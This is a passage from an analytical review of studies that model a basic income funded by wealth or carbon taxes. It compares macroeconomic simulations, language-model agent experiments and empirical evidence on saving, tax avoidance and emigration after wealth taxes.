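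Costs influence prices more in E3ME. Kőműves and colleagues tested a version in which employers' social security contributions replaced those of employees, so that firms paid part of the bill. Households as a group gained at the expense of profits, and GDP rose by 2.4% instead of 0.4%. Firms passed on some of the cost, raising the price level by 0.7 percentage points. A wealth tax on individuals would not directly raise the cost of employing people, so it should cause less inflation of this kind.

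### The same payment in a capacity-limited model

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, ran the Roosevelt study's $500 payment through its own model. In that model, households plan ahead and markets clear, as in the life-cycle models of labour supply. The group's *Options for Universal Basic Income* presents this as a direct comparison with the Roosevelt study. Chrisp reports the figures.

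| Funding for $500 a month per adult | GDP, Levy model, after 8 years | GDP, Penn Wharton, 2027 | GDP, Penn Wharton, 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government debt | +6.8% | −6.1% | −9.3% |
| Higher taxes | +1.7% | −1.7% | −1.7% |
| Money from outside the economy | not tested | −3.4% | −3.7% |

With debt funding, the two models' estimates of the same payment's effect differ by about 13% of GDP. In the Levy model, borrowing puts idle resources to work. In the Penn Wharton model, savers lend to the government instead of to firms, and by 2032 the economy has 18% less capital and people work 6.7% fewer hours.

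The tax-funded results are much closer together, although some are still positive and others negative. Penn Wharton's tax falls on wages. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Effect on Households of Different Methods of Financing a UBI* (2018) also stresses that each source of funding affects saving, consumption and work differently.

In this model, a basic income does more damage when it is funded by outside money than when it is funded by a tax on wages. People who receive the payment without paying for it are richer on average, so they reduce their hours by 5.8%, compared with 3.2% under the wage tax. Jaimovich and colleagues found the opposite, so capacity-limited models give conflicting results on how much it would help to fund a basic income without taxing work.

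In other models of this family, large payments also reduce output, as Luduvice found with $1,000 a month per household. But these models provide little information about prices. Jain Family Institute's *A Critical Review of Macroeconomic Models for Guaranteed Income* (2022) points out that they describe the long run, with wages and interest rates already adjusted for inflation, so they don't show what happens to inflation at first.

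### How far the assumptions decide the result

Chrisp concludes that the choice of model generally matters more than the design of the basic income. In one study in the review, the Fraser of Allander Institute, an economic research centre, simulated the same basic income scheme for Scotland in several ways, showing that a single assumption can have a large effect.

| Assumptions | GDP, long run | Prices, long run |
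|---|---|---|
| Outside money funds it, and people work as before | +3.5% | 0 |
| Taxes fund it, and people adjust how much they work | −2.5% | +1.1% |
| Taxes fund it, and workers demand higher wages to make up for the tax | −8.8% | +4.0% |
| Taxes fund it, workers count the payment as part of their pay, and people can leave Scotland | −15.2% | +7.2% |

Every row has the same payment, and the last three also have the same taxes. In the last row, much of the decline comes from emigration, and GDP per person falls by only 5%. In the Scottish model, moving money to the poorest fifth of households hardly raises demand for domestic output, because they buy goods with a high import content. This weakens the argument about propensities, even though these households spend a larger share of the money.

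Real cases provide limited evidence. In a study cited by Chrisp, Jones and Marinescu attribute the unchanged employment rate under Alaska's oil dividend to higher local demand, which offset people's reduced desire to work. This supports the demand-led view, but the dividend adds new money to people's budgets instead of moving it from rich to poor. Iran had very high inflation after it replaced fuel and other subsidies with cash for every household, but it also came under international sanctions at the time, so the cause is hard to identify.

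Under a permanent policy, limits on productive capacity probably matter more than they do in the demand-led studies. Firms can meet extra demand for a few years by using idle workers and machines, but once these are in use, they need new equipment to produce more. The demand-led results are more credible during a recession. In either case, a payment funded by taxing the rich adds far less to total demand than one funded by debt, so it is less likely to cause inflation.

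### A basic income with a wealth tax and a carbon tax

*Implications of basic income policies for climate goals*, by Arto, D'Alessandro and colleagues, includes a wealth tax, unlike the Levy and E3ME studies. Its model, WILIAM, links industries, energy use and the climate, and divides households in each of 21 European countries into 60 types. Each person receives a basic income equal to 10% of average disposable income from 2025 to 2050, which costs between 4% and 7% of GDP.

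In the first scenario, a wealth tax covers the whole cost. It falls on the financial assets of the 40% of households with the highest incomes, and the model calculates the rate needed. The second scenario adds a carbon tax on households' energy and transport, which starts at $50 per tonne of CO₂ and reaches $250 by 2050. In most countries, the carbon tax supplies less than 35% of the new revenue, and the wealth tax supplies the rest.

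The total wealth tax rate, including any existing tax, stays between 1% and 4.45%. If average disposable income is €20,000 and the rate is 3%, the payment is €2,000, and a person in the taxed group breaks even with financial assets of about €67,000. Someone with the same assets but a low income would pay nothing, so the tax depends on income as well as wealth.

The Gini coefficient of income falls by 0.025 to 0.051, depending on the country and scenario. Most of the fall is arithmetic. An equal payment leaves the gaps between incomes unchanged but raises the average by 10%, so a coefficient of 0.30 falls to 0.30 / 1.1, or 0.273, before the government taxes anyone. The inequality result is therefore more reliable than the results for output and jobs. The fall is smaller in every country when a carbon tax supplies part of the money, because poorer households spend a larger share of their income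 on energy and the rich pay less wealth tax.

Consumption rises because the poorest fifth of households spend nearly all their income and the richest fifth less than 60%. GDP per person grows slightly faster in most countries. Unemployment falls by up to 1.7 percentage points in 20 of the 21 countries and rises in Germany. Higher demand drives these results, as WILIAM usually has spare capacity and nobody in it chooses to work less after receiving the payment. Arto and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the payment is too small to replace a wage. The US trial found a modest reduction in work with a larger payment, so some reduction seems likely here too.

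Higher consumption also raises emissions. With only the wealth tax, CO₂ emissions increase in every country except Luxembourg, by at most 2%. Adding the carbon tax brings them below the forecast without the policy in most countries, but not in Spain, Greece or Germany. Emissions still grow from their initial level, so the combination falls well short of Europe's climate targets.

If output were fixed by capacity, emissions would rise less but could still rise. Arto and colleagues cite estimates for Europe in which each 1% of extra income adds 1.32% to a household's direct emissions between the two poorest fifths of households, but only 0.69% between the two richest fifths. Moving income to poorer households can therefore increase emissions even when total income stays the same.

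### Twenty households run by a language model

In all these studies the modeller decides how households respond to money. Hashimoto and colleagues instead let a language model choose, in an economy with a basic income and a progressive wealth tax. If M is a household's cash and τ the base tax rate, the household pays

- nothing, if its cash is more than 1.282 standard deviations below the average,
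- 2τM, if its cash is more than 1.282 standard deviations above the average,
- and τM otherwise.

The standard deviation measures how widely cash varies between households. Each household also receives a payment b of 5. One household in the paper had about 31.9 in cash, paid 3.19 at a rate of 10%, received 5, and ended up with 33.69. At this rate, a household with 5 / 0.1 = 50 in cash breaks even.

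The double rate applies to all of a rich household's cash, not only the part above the threshold. Households start with random amounts between 0 and 100, so the threshold is initially about 87. A household with 86 pays 8.6 in tax and ends up with 82.4 after receiving the payment, while one with 88 pays 17.6 and ends up with only 75.4. In a very unequal society, the exemption would apply to nobody. In the earlier example with five households, the average is 200 and the standard deviation is 305, so only households with less than −191 would be exempt.

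It is unclear whether the tax could fund the payment, because the paper gives the base rate as 10% in the sample instructions to a household but 1% in its list of settings. At the start, a 10% rate would raise about 6 per household, slightly more than the payment of 5. A 1% rate would raise about 0.6, and new money would have to cover the rest.

Poor households mostly chose to work a lot and consume little, and rich ones did the reverse. The households' instructions included the statement that people in financial difficulty should generally work hard, but removing it weakened the pattern by only 5–6%. The experiment can't measure a propensity to consume, because a household can buy only 5 to 8 units of goods per round, and moving from low to high consumption adds about 2 units whether it has gained 10 or 1,000 in cash.

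Demand in this small economy also easily exceeds what it can produce. At the start, medium work produces about 5.9 units of goods, while medium consumption uses about 6.5. The gap makes the firm raise its price by about 2% each time a household makes these choices.

Each household also gave its opinion of society. Poor households with a positive view wrote about safety and gratitude, and rich ones with a negative view wrote about taxpayers and temporary fixes. Opinions were somewhat more polarised when cash was distributed more unequally, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.22, so inequality accounted for at most about 5% of the variation. When prices moved sharply, fewer households switched between positive, neutral and negative views. No run left out the basic income and the tax, so the study can't show how the policy affected opinions, work or spending.

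### Simulating a payment of $1,000 a month

*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared an economy with a basic income to one without. It simulates up to 10,000 language-model agents, who travel, work, shop and message one another. For this experiment, the researchers based the agents on residents of Texas. They let the economy settle for 96 steps, then began paying each agent $1,000 a month and observed the next 24 steps. Agents who received the payment consumed more and scored lower on a standard depression questionnaire. The researchers say these results resemble those of the basic income trial in Texas and therefore validate the simulation.

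*Exploring Large Language Model Agents for Piloting Social Experiments* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment and proposes such simulations as a cheap way to try out a study before recruiting people. It reports the same two effects and says the experiment covers the equivalent of ten years. If each step in AgentSociety is a month, its 120 steps also make ten years, but the agents receive the payment only in the last two years.

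The second paper includes the instructions that agents receive, which mention a progressive income tax but no wealth tax. Each month, an agent reads about its job, savings, taxes and basic income, along with prices and the interest rate. It then returns its willingness to work and the share of its savings and income that it will spend, each as a number between 0 and 1.

When agents choose what share of their savings and income to spend, a payment raises consumption unless they lower that share enough to offset the larger budget. For example, an agent with $10,000 in savings and $3,000 in income that chooses to spend 20% of the total spends $2,600. With $1,000 more and the same choice, it spends $2,800.

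In interviews, agents said the payment covered essential expenses but raised concerns about inflation and people leaving work. Some complained that negative interest rates were reducing their savings, and one mentioned an hourly wage of $3.90, far below the US minimum wage. The simulated economy therefore differed from the real one in ways that could affect spending.

### Whether matching a real trial is evidence

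A language model's training data may include reports on basic income trials. Even if the results from Texas are not in the data, many articles saying that people with more money spend more and worry less will be. An agent can then give the expected answer without any realistic process behind it.

Piao and colleagues reject this explanation for the piloting experiments, arguing that the results come from agents reasoning, planning and acting rather than recalling known findings. But agents can use remembered findings while they reason, so the argument doesn't rule out recall. They report no check for leaked data for basic income, only for a separate experiment on travel during a hurricane, where the real data were private. In that check, they asked language models for the actual fall in travel. One model declined to give a figure. Another answered 16%, but found no specific figure when it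 could search the web.

The comparison is also a weak test because it checks only the direction of two effects. Almost any rule in which people spend part of their income would produce the right direction for consumption. The result for depression may not match the US trial, where well-being improved only in the first year. A simulation in which the benefit lasted would contradict that finding.

Thirty-five people rated the agents' daily behaviour 6.65 out of 10 for plausibility and 7.28 for consistency. These ratings show that the agents' days looked fairly natural, but they don't measure whether the agents respond to money as real people do.

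A better test would use findings that common sense wouldn't predict, such as the US trial's findings that recipients' partners worked fewer hours and that recipients didn't get better jobs. Agents that reproduced these results, including their sizes, would be more convincing, although these results could also be in a recent language model's training data.

Researchers could avoid the problem by running the simulation and publishing its predictions for work and spending before the planned follow-up of the US trial appears. They could then compare the simulation's errors with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that everyone returns to the hours they worked before the trial.

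## How wealth taxes change saving, investment and the tax base

A wealth tax can fund a basic income only from wealth that people still own and declare after the tax begins. Agents in the simplest exchange models don't react to the tax, but real wealth owners can save less, hide assets or leave the country. A government could tax the income from wealth instead, which would change who pays and how they respond.

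### Taxing wealth or the income from it

A 2% wealth tax takes half the return of someone who earns 4% a year on their wealth, but only a fifth of the return of someone who earns 10%. A 50% tax on capital income, such as interest, dividends and profits, takes half from both. For people who each own 100, the yearly bills are:

| Return | 2% wealth tax | Share of return taken | 50% capital income tax |
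|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | no return to tax | 0 |
| 4% | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 2 | 20% | 5 |
| 20% | 2 | 10% | 10 |

If r is a person's rate of return, a wealth tax at rate τ costs τw and a capital income tax at rate k costs krw. The two bills are equal if

τ = kr

When everyone earns the same return, a government can choose rates that satisfy this equation. The two taxes are then equivalent, because each person pays the same amount under either tax and has the same incentive to save. When returns differ, no pair of rates satisfies the equation for everyone, and switching to the wealth tax shifts part of the tax burden from people with high returns to people with low returns.

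*Use It or Lose It* (Guvenen, Kambourov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two brothers who each own $100 million. Fredo earns nothing on his wealth and Michael earns 20%. The government needs $5 million. A 25% capital income tax takes all of it from Michael, who ends up with $115 million while Fredo keeps $100 million. A 2.5% wealth tax takes $2.5 million from each, which leaves Michael with $117.5 million and Fredo with $97.5 million.

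If the government paid the revenue back equally, each brother would receive $2.5 million, the same amount he would pay under the wealth tax. Under the capital income tax, $2.5 million would move from Michael to Fredo.

In Banzhaf's exchange model, by contrast, a wealth tax reduced inequality far more than a tax on gains. But Banzhaf compared the taxes by rate, without making them raise equal revenue. The agents also gained through fair bets, so none of them had persistently higher returns.

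### How a wealth tax could improve investment

Guvenen and colleagues argue that a wealth tax leaves more money with people who use it better. They tested the idea in a life-cycle model of the US economy, in which people work, save and can run a business, and differ in business ability. They can borrow to expand, but only up to a limit that depends on their wealth. Children inherit their parents' fortunes but not always their ability, so some large fortunes belong to people who earn little on them.

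The researchers replaced a 25% tax on capital income with a 1.19% wealth tax that kept total revenue the same. In the long run, output rose by 9.2%, wages by 8% and the capital stock by 16.4%. The average welfare gain for newborns was equivalent to a 7% increase in consumption. The richest 1%'s share of wealth rose from 36% to 43%, but 68% of the population gained, mostly through higher wages. Retired people lost slightly because their pensions stayed fixed while they paid more tax on their savings.

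Part of the gain comes from taxing capital less. Higher wages raise labour tax revenue, so capital tax revenue can fall from 6.1% to 3.9% of GDP. A government that wanted extra money for a basic income couldn't give up this revenue.

The argument also depends on why returns differ:

- **Ability.** If Michael's 20% came from one lucky year, leaving him with more money wouldn't put it to better use. His advantage has to last.
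- **Market power.** When Guvenen and colleagues removed differences in ability, so that high returns came only from monopoly profits, even the best wealth tax left people 1.4% to 1.7% worse off than the existing capital income tax. An AI company whose profits come mainly from market power would fit this case better.
- **Limits on borrowing.** If Michael could borrow Fredo's money freely, it would reach the better business under either tax. Easier borrowing in the model reduced the gains but did not eliminate them.

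The effect of a wealth tax also depends on how the government values businesses. Suppose two companies each own equipment worth 100, but investors would pay 300 for the more profitable one. A 2% tax on book value, which counts the equipment, costs each owner 2. A 2% tax on market value costs the owner of the more profitable company 6, which undoes part of the benefit. The study assumes the tax is on book value.

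In the main results of Guvenen and colleagues, a wealth tax replaces the capital income tax. They also tested adding a 2% wealth tax to existing US taxes, with the revenue either wasted or used to cut taxes on labour. The results ranged from almost no change in welfare to a loss of about 10%. A wealth tax that funds a basic income would usually be added to existing taxes too, but they did not test paying out the revenue equally, which would help poor households more than wasting it.

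### Less saving by wealthy people

A wealth tax lowers the return on saving, which makes spending now more attractive. But it also makes people poorer, so someone who wants to leave a certain amount to their children may save more to make up for the tax. Overall saving could therefore rise or fall, and data are needed to determine which.

*Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation* (Jakobsen et al., 2019) studies Denmark, which cut its top wealth tax rate from 2.2% to 1% starting in 1989 and abolished the tax in 1997. The reform also doubled the tax-free amount for married couples but not for single people, so couples between roughly the 98th and 99th percentiles of wealth stopped paying. The researchers compared these couples with similar households that the change did not affect. For richer households, the comparison group was those already at a cap on total personal taxes, who gained nothing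 from a lower wealth tax.

Eight years later, the tax cut had raised taxable wealth by about 19% among the moderately wealthy and 31% among the very wealthy. About a tenth of the first increase and a fifth of the second arose because people who pay less tax have more left even if they change nothing. The researchers then fitted a life-cycle model to these results, and the model predicted increases of 30% and 65% after 30 years.

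These figures include changes in avoidance as well as in saving. Danish banks and other institutions reported most assets directly to the tax authority, which limited what people could hide. The study covers people who were already wealthy, so it can't show whether the tax discouraged others from trying to build a fortune.

### Less saving for emergencies

A basic income affects a different group of savers. Many people save in case they lose their job, and a payment that continues after a job loss makes this less necessary.

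Suppose someone earns 100 this year. Next year they will earn 100 again with a probability of 90%, or lose their job and live on a benefit of 20. They earn no interest and choose their saving to maximise

ln(spending this year) + the expected value of ln(spending next year)

If people were certain to receive the average of next year's two possible incomes, they would save only enough to spend the same in both years. Anything they save beyond that is for emergencies.

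| Policy | Income with a job | Income without one | Total saving | Saving for emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No basic income | 100 | 20 | 11.3 | 7.3 |
| Basic income of 20 | 120 | 40 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Basic income of 40 | 140 | 60 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Basic income of 20 replaces the benefit | 120 | 20 | 15.0 | 10.0 |

A basic income paid on top of unemployment benefits reduces emergency saving. If it replaces those benefits, losing a job reduces people's income more than before, so they save more.

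In the life-cycle model by Jaimovich and colleagues, the drop in emergency saving alone cut capital per worker by 7%. Under the common assumption that capital receives a third of output, that lowers output per worker by about 2.4%. The loss could be smaller in an open economy, where foreign savers can supply some of the missing capital.

Jakobsen and colleagues think the wealthy save mainly for later life and to leave money behind, and that emergency saving is unimportant for them. People who reached the top 1% of wealth in Denmark were on average still in the top 2% at age 90. A basic income therefore reduces saving mainly among people with modest wealth, while the tax that funds it affects saving among the wealthy.

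This can make wealth inequality look worse even though poorer people are more secure. In the earlier example with five households, who own 0, 10, 40, 150 and 800, suppose the second and third spent a quarter of their savings because they felt more secure. The Gini coefficient would rise from 0.696 to 0.706. One round of the 2% tax with equal payments lowers it by 0.014, so this spending would cancel about 70% of the improvement.

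### Avoidance and under-reporting

People can also keep their wealth and report less of it. The best evidence comes from Switzerland, where each canton sets its own wealth tax. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues, 2022) compared cantons that changed their rates by different amounts between 2003 and 2015. Cutting the tax rate by one percentage point raised reported wealth by at least 43% after six years.

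They then examined the canton of Lucerne, which halved its tax in 2009. The neighbouring canton of Bern cut its own by only about 14%, after a narrow decision against a larger reform. By 2015, reported wealth in Lucerne had risen by about 34% relative to Bern. Individual tax records allowed the researchers to divide up the increase:

| Source of the increase | Share |
|---|---|
| Taxpayers moving between places | 24% |
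| Higher house prices | 21% |
| More saving, including the tax saved | at most 6% |
| Financial assets of people who stayed | 49% |

Brülhart and colleagues attribute most of the last item to people declaring wealth they had previously hidden, which they could do because Swiss banks did not report customers' accounts to the tax authority. In household surveys, income from wealth grew 30 percentage points faster in Lucerne than in Bern, while saving grew only 3.5 points faster, which suggests that many of the assets already existed. But formal admissions of hidden wealth account for only about 1.5% of the total increase, so the conclusion rests mainly on ruling out other causes.

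The relative tax cut in Lucerne was only about 0.18 percentage points, so any estimate for a one-point change extrapolates well beyond what was observed. The cut reduced revenue despite the large response, because half the rate on 34% more wealth raises about 67% of the original amount.

Brülhart and colleagues also collected estimates from other countries. The table shows how much taxable wealth rises for each percentage point cut from the tax rate.

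| Place | Taxpayers studied | Method | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | top 4% | clustering at a threshold | 0.3% |
| Colombia | top 1% | clustering at a threshold | 0.6–2% |
| Netherlands | people above €17,000 | tax reform | 14% |
| Denmark | 98th to 99th percentile | tax reform | 17% |
| Denmark | top 1% | tax reform | 25% |
| Catalonia | top 1% | tax reform | 32% |
| Switzerland | top 34% | tax reform | 43% |

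Studies that count how many people report wealth just below the tax threshold produce small estimates of the response, because few people are near the threshold and asset prices make it hard to end up at a precise level of wealth. Studies of tax reforms also capture changes in saving and in how much wealth people further above the threshold hide, so they are a better guide to revenue.

The choice of avoidance estimate affects simulation results. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) uses a Swiss threshold estimate, so in its model a 1% tax reduces declared wealth by only about 0.75%.

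### Emigration

Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues (2025), in *Taxing Top Wealth*, measured how many wealthy people leave a country because of a wealth tax. Sweden abolished its wealth tax in 2007. The official rate had been 1.5%, but exemptions, especially for owners of private companies, lowered the average rate at the top to about 0.5%. The researchers compared people who had paid the tax with somewhat less wealthy people who had not.

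Abolishing Sweden's wealth tax reduced the rate at which wealthy people left the country by about 30%. Few had been leaving, so the long-run effect on the number of wealthy people living there was small. Each percentage point of wealth tax reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2%. Two earlier Danish reforms had similar effects.

When a business owner left, employment in their companies fell by about a third, mainly because some companies closed. Other firms absorbed 45% of the companies that disappeared, and most employees lost little income. Combining these effects, the study estimates that an extra percentage point of wealth tax reduces national employment by 0.02% and investment by 0.07% through emigration.

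A newer study, *Curbing Tax Flight?* (Blandhol, 2025), found a much stronger response in Norway. In 2022, the government raised the wealth tax from 0.85% to 0.95%, and to 1.1% on wealth above 20 million kroner (about $2 million). It also raised the tax on dividends from 31.6% to 35.2%. The study compared households worth more than 100 million kroner with households worth 15 to 25 million, whose average wealth tax hardly changed. Yearly emigration rose from 0.2% to over 2% among the richer group but did not change significantly in the other group.

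Blandhol used these results to calibrate a model in which owners choose where to live and run their companies. In the long run, wealth tax revenue falls by more than 80%, mostly because of emigration, and output falls by 1.3%. A 1% exit tax on the market value of a departing owner's company reduces emigration and the loss of revenue, and makes the reform's net effect on output positive.

The 80% figure is much less certain than the jump in emigration. The data end in 2022, and some people may have brought forward a move they would have made anyway. If 2% of the very wealthy left every year and nobody replaced them, 45% would have left after 30 years, but if emigration returned to 0.2% a year, only 6% would have left. The dividend tax may also explain part of the response. On the other hand, Jakobsen and colleagues studied tax cuts and acknowledge that people might respond differently to increases,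 so their small estimate may be too low for a new tax.

### A simulation of evasion by the richest

Barros and Martins added evasion to an agent-based model of random growth. In each step, every agent's wealth either doubles or stays the same, with equal probability. An agent who owns a share s of all wealth pays tax at the rate

A + ps

where A is a flat rate and p makes the tax progressive. The government then pays out a fraction R of the revenue.

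In the evasion runs, A was 5% and p was 20%. Any of the 100 agents who owned at least 10% of all wealth could evade some or all of the progressive part of the tax. An agent with 20% of the wealth should pay 9%, but pays only 5% with full evasion. An agent just below the threshold pays almost 7%.

When the government paid nothing back, full evasion always ended with one agent owning everything, no matter how steep the official tax was. Evasion made the tax flat at the top, and a flat tax can't counteract luck unless the government pays some of the revenue back. When the government paid back 20% of the revenue in equal shares, no agent ended up with everything, but inequality was still much higher than without evasion.

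Barros and Martins also compared equal payments with payments that favour poorer agents. An agent's payment depended on its rank n, counted from the richest, through the factor

n² / (30 + n²)

Inequality reportedly fell faster and further than with equal payments. But with 1,000 agents, the formula multiplies the payment by 0.03 for the richest agent, 0.77 for the tenth richest and 0.99 for the fiftieth richest. Nearly everyone receives the full payment, and the few who don't are so rich that the reduction hardly matters to them. The formula therefore doesn't explain why the improvement was so large.

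The model also shows how a tax can shrink its own base if the money leaves the economy. Wealth grows by an average of 50% per step, so a flat tax above one third makes total wealth fall if none of the revenue is paid back. With 5% growth, the limit would be 4.8%. Evasion in the model doesn't depend on the tax rate or the risk of getting caught, so the simulation can't predict how much evasion a government should expect.

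### How a smaller tax base cuts the payment

In the five-household example, a 2% tax on fully declared wealth funds a payment of 4 to each household. Almost all the risk to that payment comes from the household with 800. The table shows what happens if that household hides half its wealth, owns half as much because it saved less in earlier years, or moves abroad with all its wealth.

| Richest household | Payment to each household | Break-even wealth | Gini after one round |
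|---|---|---|---|
| Declares 800 | 4 | 200 | 0.682 |
| Hides 400 | 2.4 | 120 | 0.688 |
| Owns only 400 | 2.4 | 120 | 0.614 |
| Moves abroad | 1 | 50 | 0.588 |

When the richest household hides wealth, part of the cost shifts to the middle. The household with 150 still pays 3 in tax but receives 2.4 instead of 4, so it loses 0.6 instead of gaining 1.

Lower saving and emigration reduce the Gini coefficient, but they also reduce the payment. The poorest household would be better off in the more unequal society, where it receives a payment of 4, so wealth inequality alone is not enough to judge the policy.

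For a whole population, suppose average wealth is 200 before anyone responds, and each extra point of tax shrinks the base by the same proportion. The yearly payment per household is then:

| Tax rate | No response | Swedish emigration only | Danish response, top 1% | Swiss response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.00 | 1.96 | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| 2% | 4.00 | 3.84 | 2.56 | 1.96 |
| 3% | 6.00 | 5.65 | 3.07 | 2.05 |
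| 4% | 8.00 | 7.38 | 3.28 | 1.91 |

If people respond as strongly as they did in Switzerland, the payment peaks at a tax rate of about 2.8% and falls at higher rates. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a country where banks report assets to the tax authority, because people in Switzerland could hide financial wealth and can move between cantons more easily than between countries. The calculation also assumes that responses to small tax changes apply at much higher rates.

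A higher wealth tax can also reduce revenue from other taxes. Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) calculate that the government loses 22 cents to emigration and 54 cents to changes among people who stay for each extra dollar the tax would raise if nobody responded. These losses include income and business taxes. That leaves 24 cents, so funding an extra dollar of basic income would require a tax increase that would raise about $4.20 if nobody responded.

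Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much more a dollar matters to recipients than to taxpayers. If a dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much, as the logarithm in the emergency saving example implies, the exchange is worthwhile when recipients typically spend less than about a quarter of what taxpayers spend. A tax on very large fortunes could easily meet this condition, but one that reached far into the middle class might not.

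## Simulations of automation that compare wealth taxes, income taxes and basic income

Wossnig simulated an economy in which machines and software take over more and more tasks, and compared several policies, including a wealth tax and an income tax that funds a basic income. The model has 2,000 households that earn different returns on their wealth, and its accounts are stock-flow consistent.

### Accounts, production and automation

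Households, firms, the government and the rest of the world each have a balance sheet. The total value of shares in firms equals the value of the capital stock, so if the government acquires existing shares, households or foreigners must own fewer.

Firms combine labour L and capital K to produce output Y:

Y = A[(1 − I)^(1/e) (A_L L)^((e−1)/e) + I^(1/e) (A_K K)^((e−1)/e)]^(e/(e−1))

Here, I is the share of tasks that capital performs, e measures how easily capital and labour replace each other, and A, A_L and A_K measure productivity. Wossnig sets e to 0.6, so adding capital makes the remaining human work more valuable. Automation raises I from 0.50 to about 0.95.

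With A_L and A_K equal to 1 and the model's starting capital of 5 per person, capital owners' share of income under the formula is about 25% before automation and 98% after it. High profits then lead to more investment, which lowers the share. It falls to 91% with ten times as much capital and 68% with a hundred times as much. The loss to workers therefore depends on how much capital has grown since automation.

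Output always equals what the available workers and capital can produce. Households spend 85% of their income from work, 35% of their income from capital and 3% of the value of their shares. Whatever households and the government don't use becomes investment.

Each run lasts 600 periods, and Wossnig mostly reports results from the end. The interest, depreciation and return figures are annual rates, so the results describe an economy after several centuries of the same policy. They don't show what a government could achieve in a few decades.

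### How returns, taxes and payments enter

Wealth concentrates in this model because some households earn higher returns than others. A household one standard deviation above the average earns 5 percentage points more on its shares. On average, it keeps 92% of this advantage from one year to the next, so half of it disappears in about eight years. A few households don't end up with all the wealth because newcomers with little wealth replace 2% of households each year and workers can buy shares from their wages. Without taxes, the wealth Gini coefficient settles at about 0.63, and the richest 1% own about 24% of household wealth.

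The government collects the wealth tax partly in cash and partly in shares. Households respond by declaring slightly less wealth and moving some abroad, but these responses are far smaller than those researchers measured after tax reforms in Switzerland and Denmark. The government pays the basic income to households in cash.

### The main comparison

| Policy | Basic income | Wealth Gini | Government's net worth, in years of output |
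|---|---|---|---|
| No government | No | 0.63 | 0 |
| 30% income tax | Yes | 0.58 | positive |
| Wealth tax | None described | 0.15 | about 5 to 7 |
| Progressive wealth tax | None described | 0.17 | about 5 to 7 |
| 15% income tax, with state ownership or a citizens' fund | Yes | not stated | about −420 |

Wossnig concludes that wealth taxes reduce wealth inequality sharply and income taxes barely do. But the comparison changes both the tax and what the government does with the money. The government pays a basic income under the income tax, while under the wealth taxes it saves its surplus in a fund of shares, and the paper never mentions a basic income in these cases. The table therefore can't show how well a basic income funded by a wealth tax would work.

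A Gini coefficient for wealth also doesn't count any part of a basic income that households spend, and the main comparison includes no measure of consumption inequality.

Household wealth excludes the government's fund, which ends up owning most of the shares in the economy. The coefficient of 0.15 therefore describes only the distribution of privately held wealth. Poor households might own more than they would without the tax, or the gap might be smaller only because rich households own much less.

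### Why a tax can reduce inequality without paying anyone

In the exchange models, a flat wealth tax does not change relative wealth unless the government pays the revenue back. Wossnig's result differs, probably because households also save from their wages.

Suppose two households own 100 and 900, and each saves 10 a year from wages. Leaving out returns, the gap between them stays at 800 as long as there is no tax. With a 2% wealth tax, each household's wealth changes from w to

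0.98w + 10

every year. Both move towards 10 / 0.02 = 500, and the gap disappears, even if the government keeps all the revenue. Savings from wages do the job that an equal payment does in the exchange models.

This mechanism weakens if automation leaves workers with little to save. A basic income could then replace lost wages as a source of savings, if recipients didn't spend it all. That is a good reason to test the two policies together, but Wossnig didn't do so.

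### The effect of the tax rate

Most of the reduction in inequality comes from the first percentage point of tax. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.63 to 0.19 with a 1% tax and to 0.15 with a 2% tax, but is about 0.17 at both 3% and 5%.

Wossnig suggests that higher rates mostly push capital abroad, but this distorts measured inequality too little to explain why inequality stops falling. The model records each household's foreign wealth and adds it back to calculate "true" inequality. With a 2% tax, the measured and true coefficients are both about 0.15. With a 5% tax, households hold about 7.6% of their wealth abroad, and the measured coefficient is 0.17 compared with a true one of 0.16. Inequality more likely stops falling because some differences remain at any tax rate, such as those between established households and newcomers who start with little.

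Wossnig also reports that introducing a wealth tax later leaves more inequality at the end of the simulation, and that this extra inequality grows more than proportionally with the delay. However, a late tax has less time to work before the simulation stops, so this is weak evidence that waiting does permanent damage. Some of the graphs on timing and related questions also come from earlier versions of the model.

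### Why the 15% income tax fails

The governments that rely on a 15% income tax spend 10% of output on running costs and also pay a basic income. If all output counted as taxable income, they would have 5% of output left for the basic income. They spend more than they collect, so they borrow the difference at 2% interest and then borrow again to pay the interest.

The final debt of 420 years of output is so large mainly because the simulation runs for a long time. If output stayed constant and the government ran a yearly deficit of 5% of output before interest, its debt would reach that level after about 260 years. Real lenders would stop lending much earlier. The figure therefore shows that the budget never balances, but it doesn't measure how severe a crisis would be.

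It isn't evidence against basic income in general either, because the government with a 30% income tax also pays a basic income and stays solvent. Wossnig also concludes that a government's solvency depends on collecting enough tax to cover the spending it has promised.

### When the owner of the AI lives in the country

A more detailed version of the model separates robots, which work alongside people in routine jobs, from AI, which does so in cognitive jobs. Cognitive jobs employ the more skilled half of the workforce. AI starts spreading later than robots but spreads faster, and it eventually performs about 99% of cognitive tasks.

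This version also adds an AI rent, the profit an owner of AI models earns above the competitive cost of providing them. Wossnig sets it at a quarter of the value produced by cognitive work, which accounts for about half of output, so the rent is about 13% of output every year.

If the owners live in the country, the rent makes its wealthier households richer. The wealth Gini coefficient is about 0.60, compared with 0.54 when the same rent goes abroad, and the richest tenth own about 47% of household wealth instead of 44%. The richest 1% still own about 17%, because the model divides the rent among all shareholders in proportion to their holdings. In reality, a few founders and early investors may receive much more of it.

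A wealth tax can reach these owners, but a 5% rate lowers the coefficient only from 0.60 to roughly 0.54. In the main comparison, the same rate lowered it from 0.63 to about 0.17. Wossnig doesn't explain the difference. The version with an AI rent is closer to the situation that a wealth tax is supposed to address, so its result deserves at least as much weight as that of the main comparison.

### When the rent goes abroad

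Suppose a foreign company owns the AI, as is largely the case in the UK. The local business pays the owner a licence fee and can deduct it from its taxable profit, so corporate tax doesn't capture the rent. A wealth tax on residents doesn't capture it either, because the valuable asset, the AI model, belongs to a non-resident.

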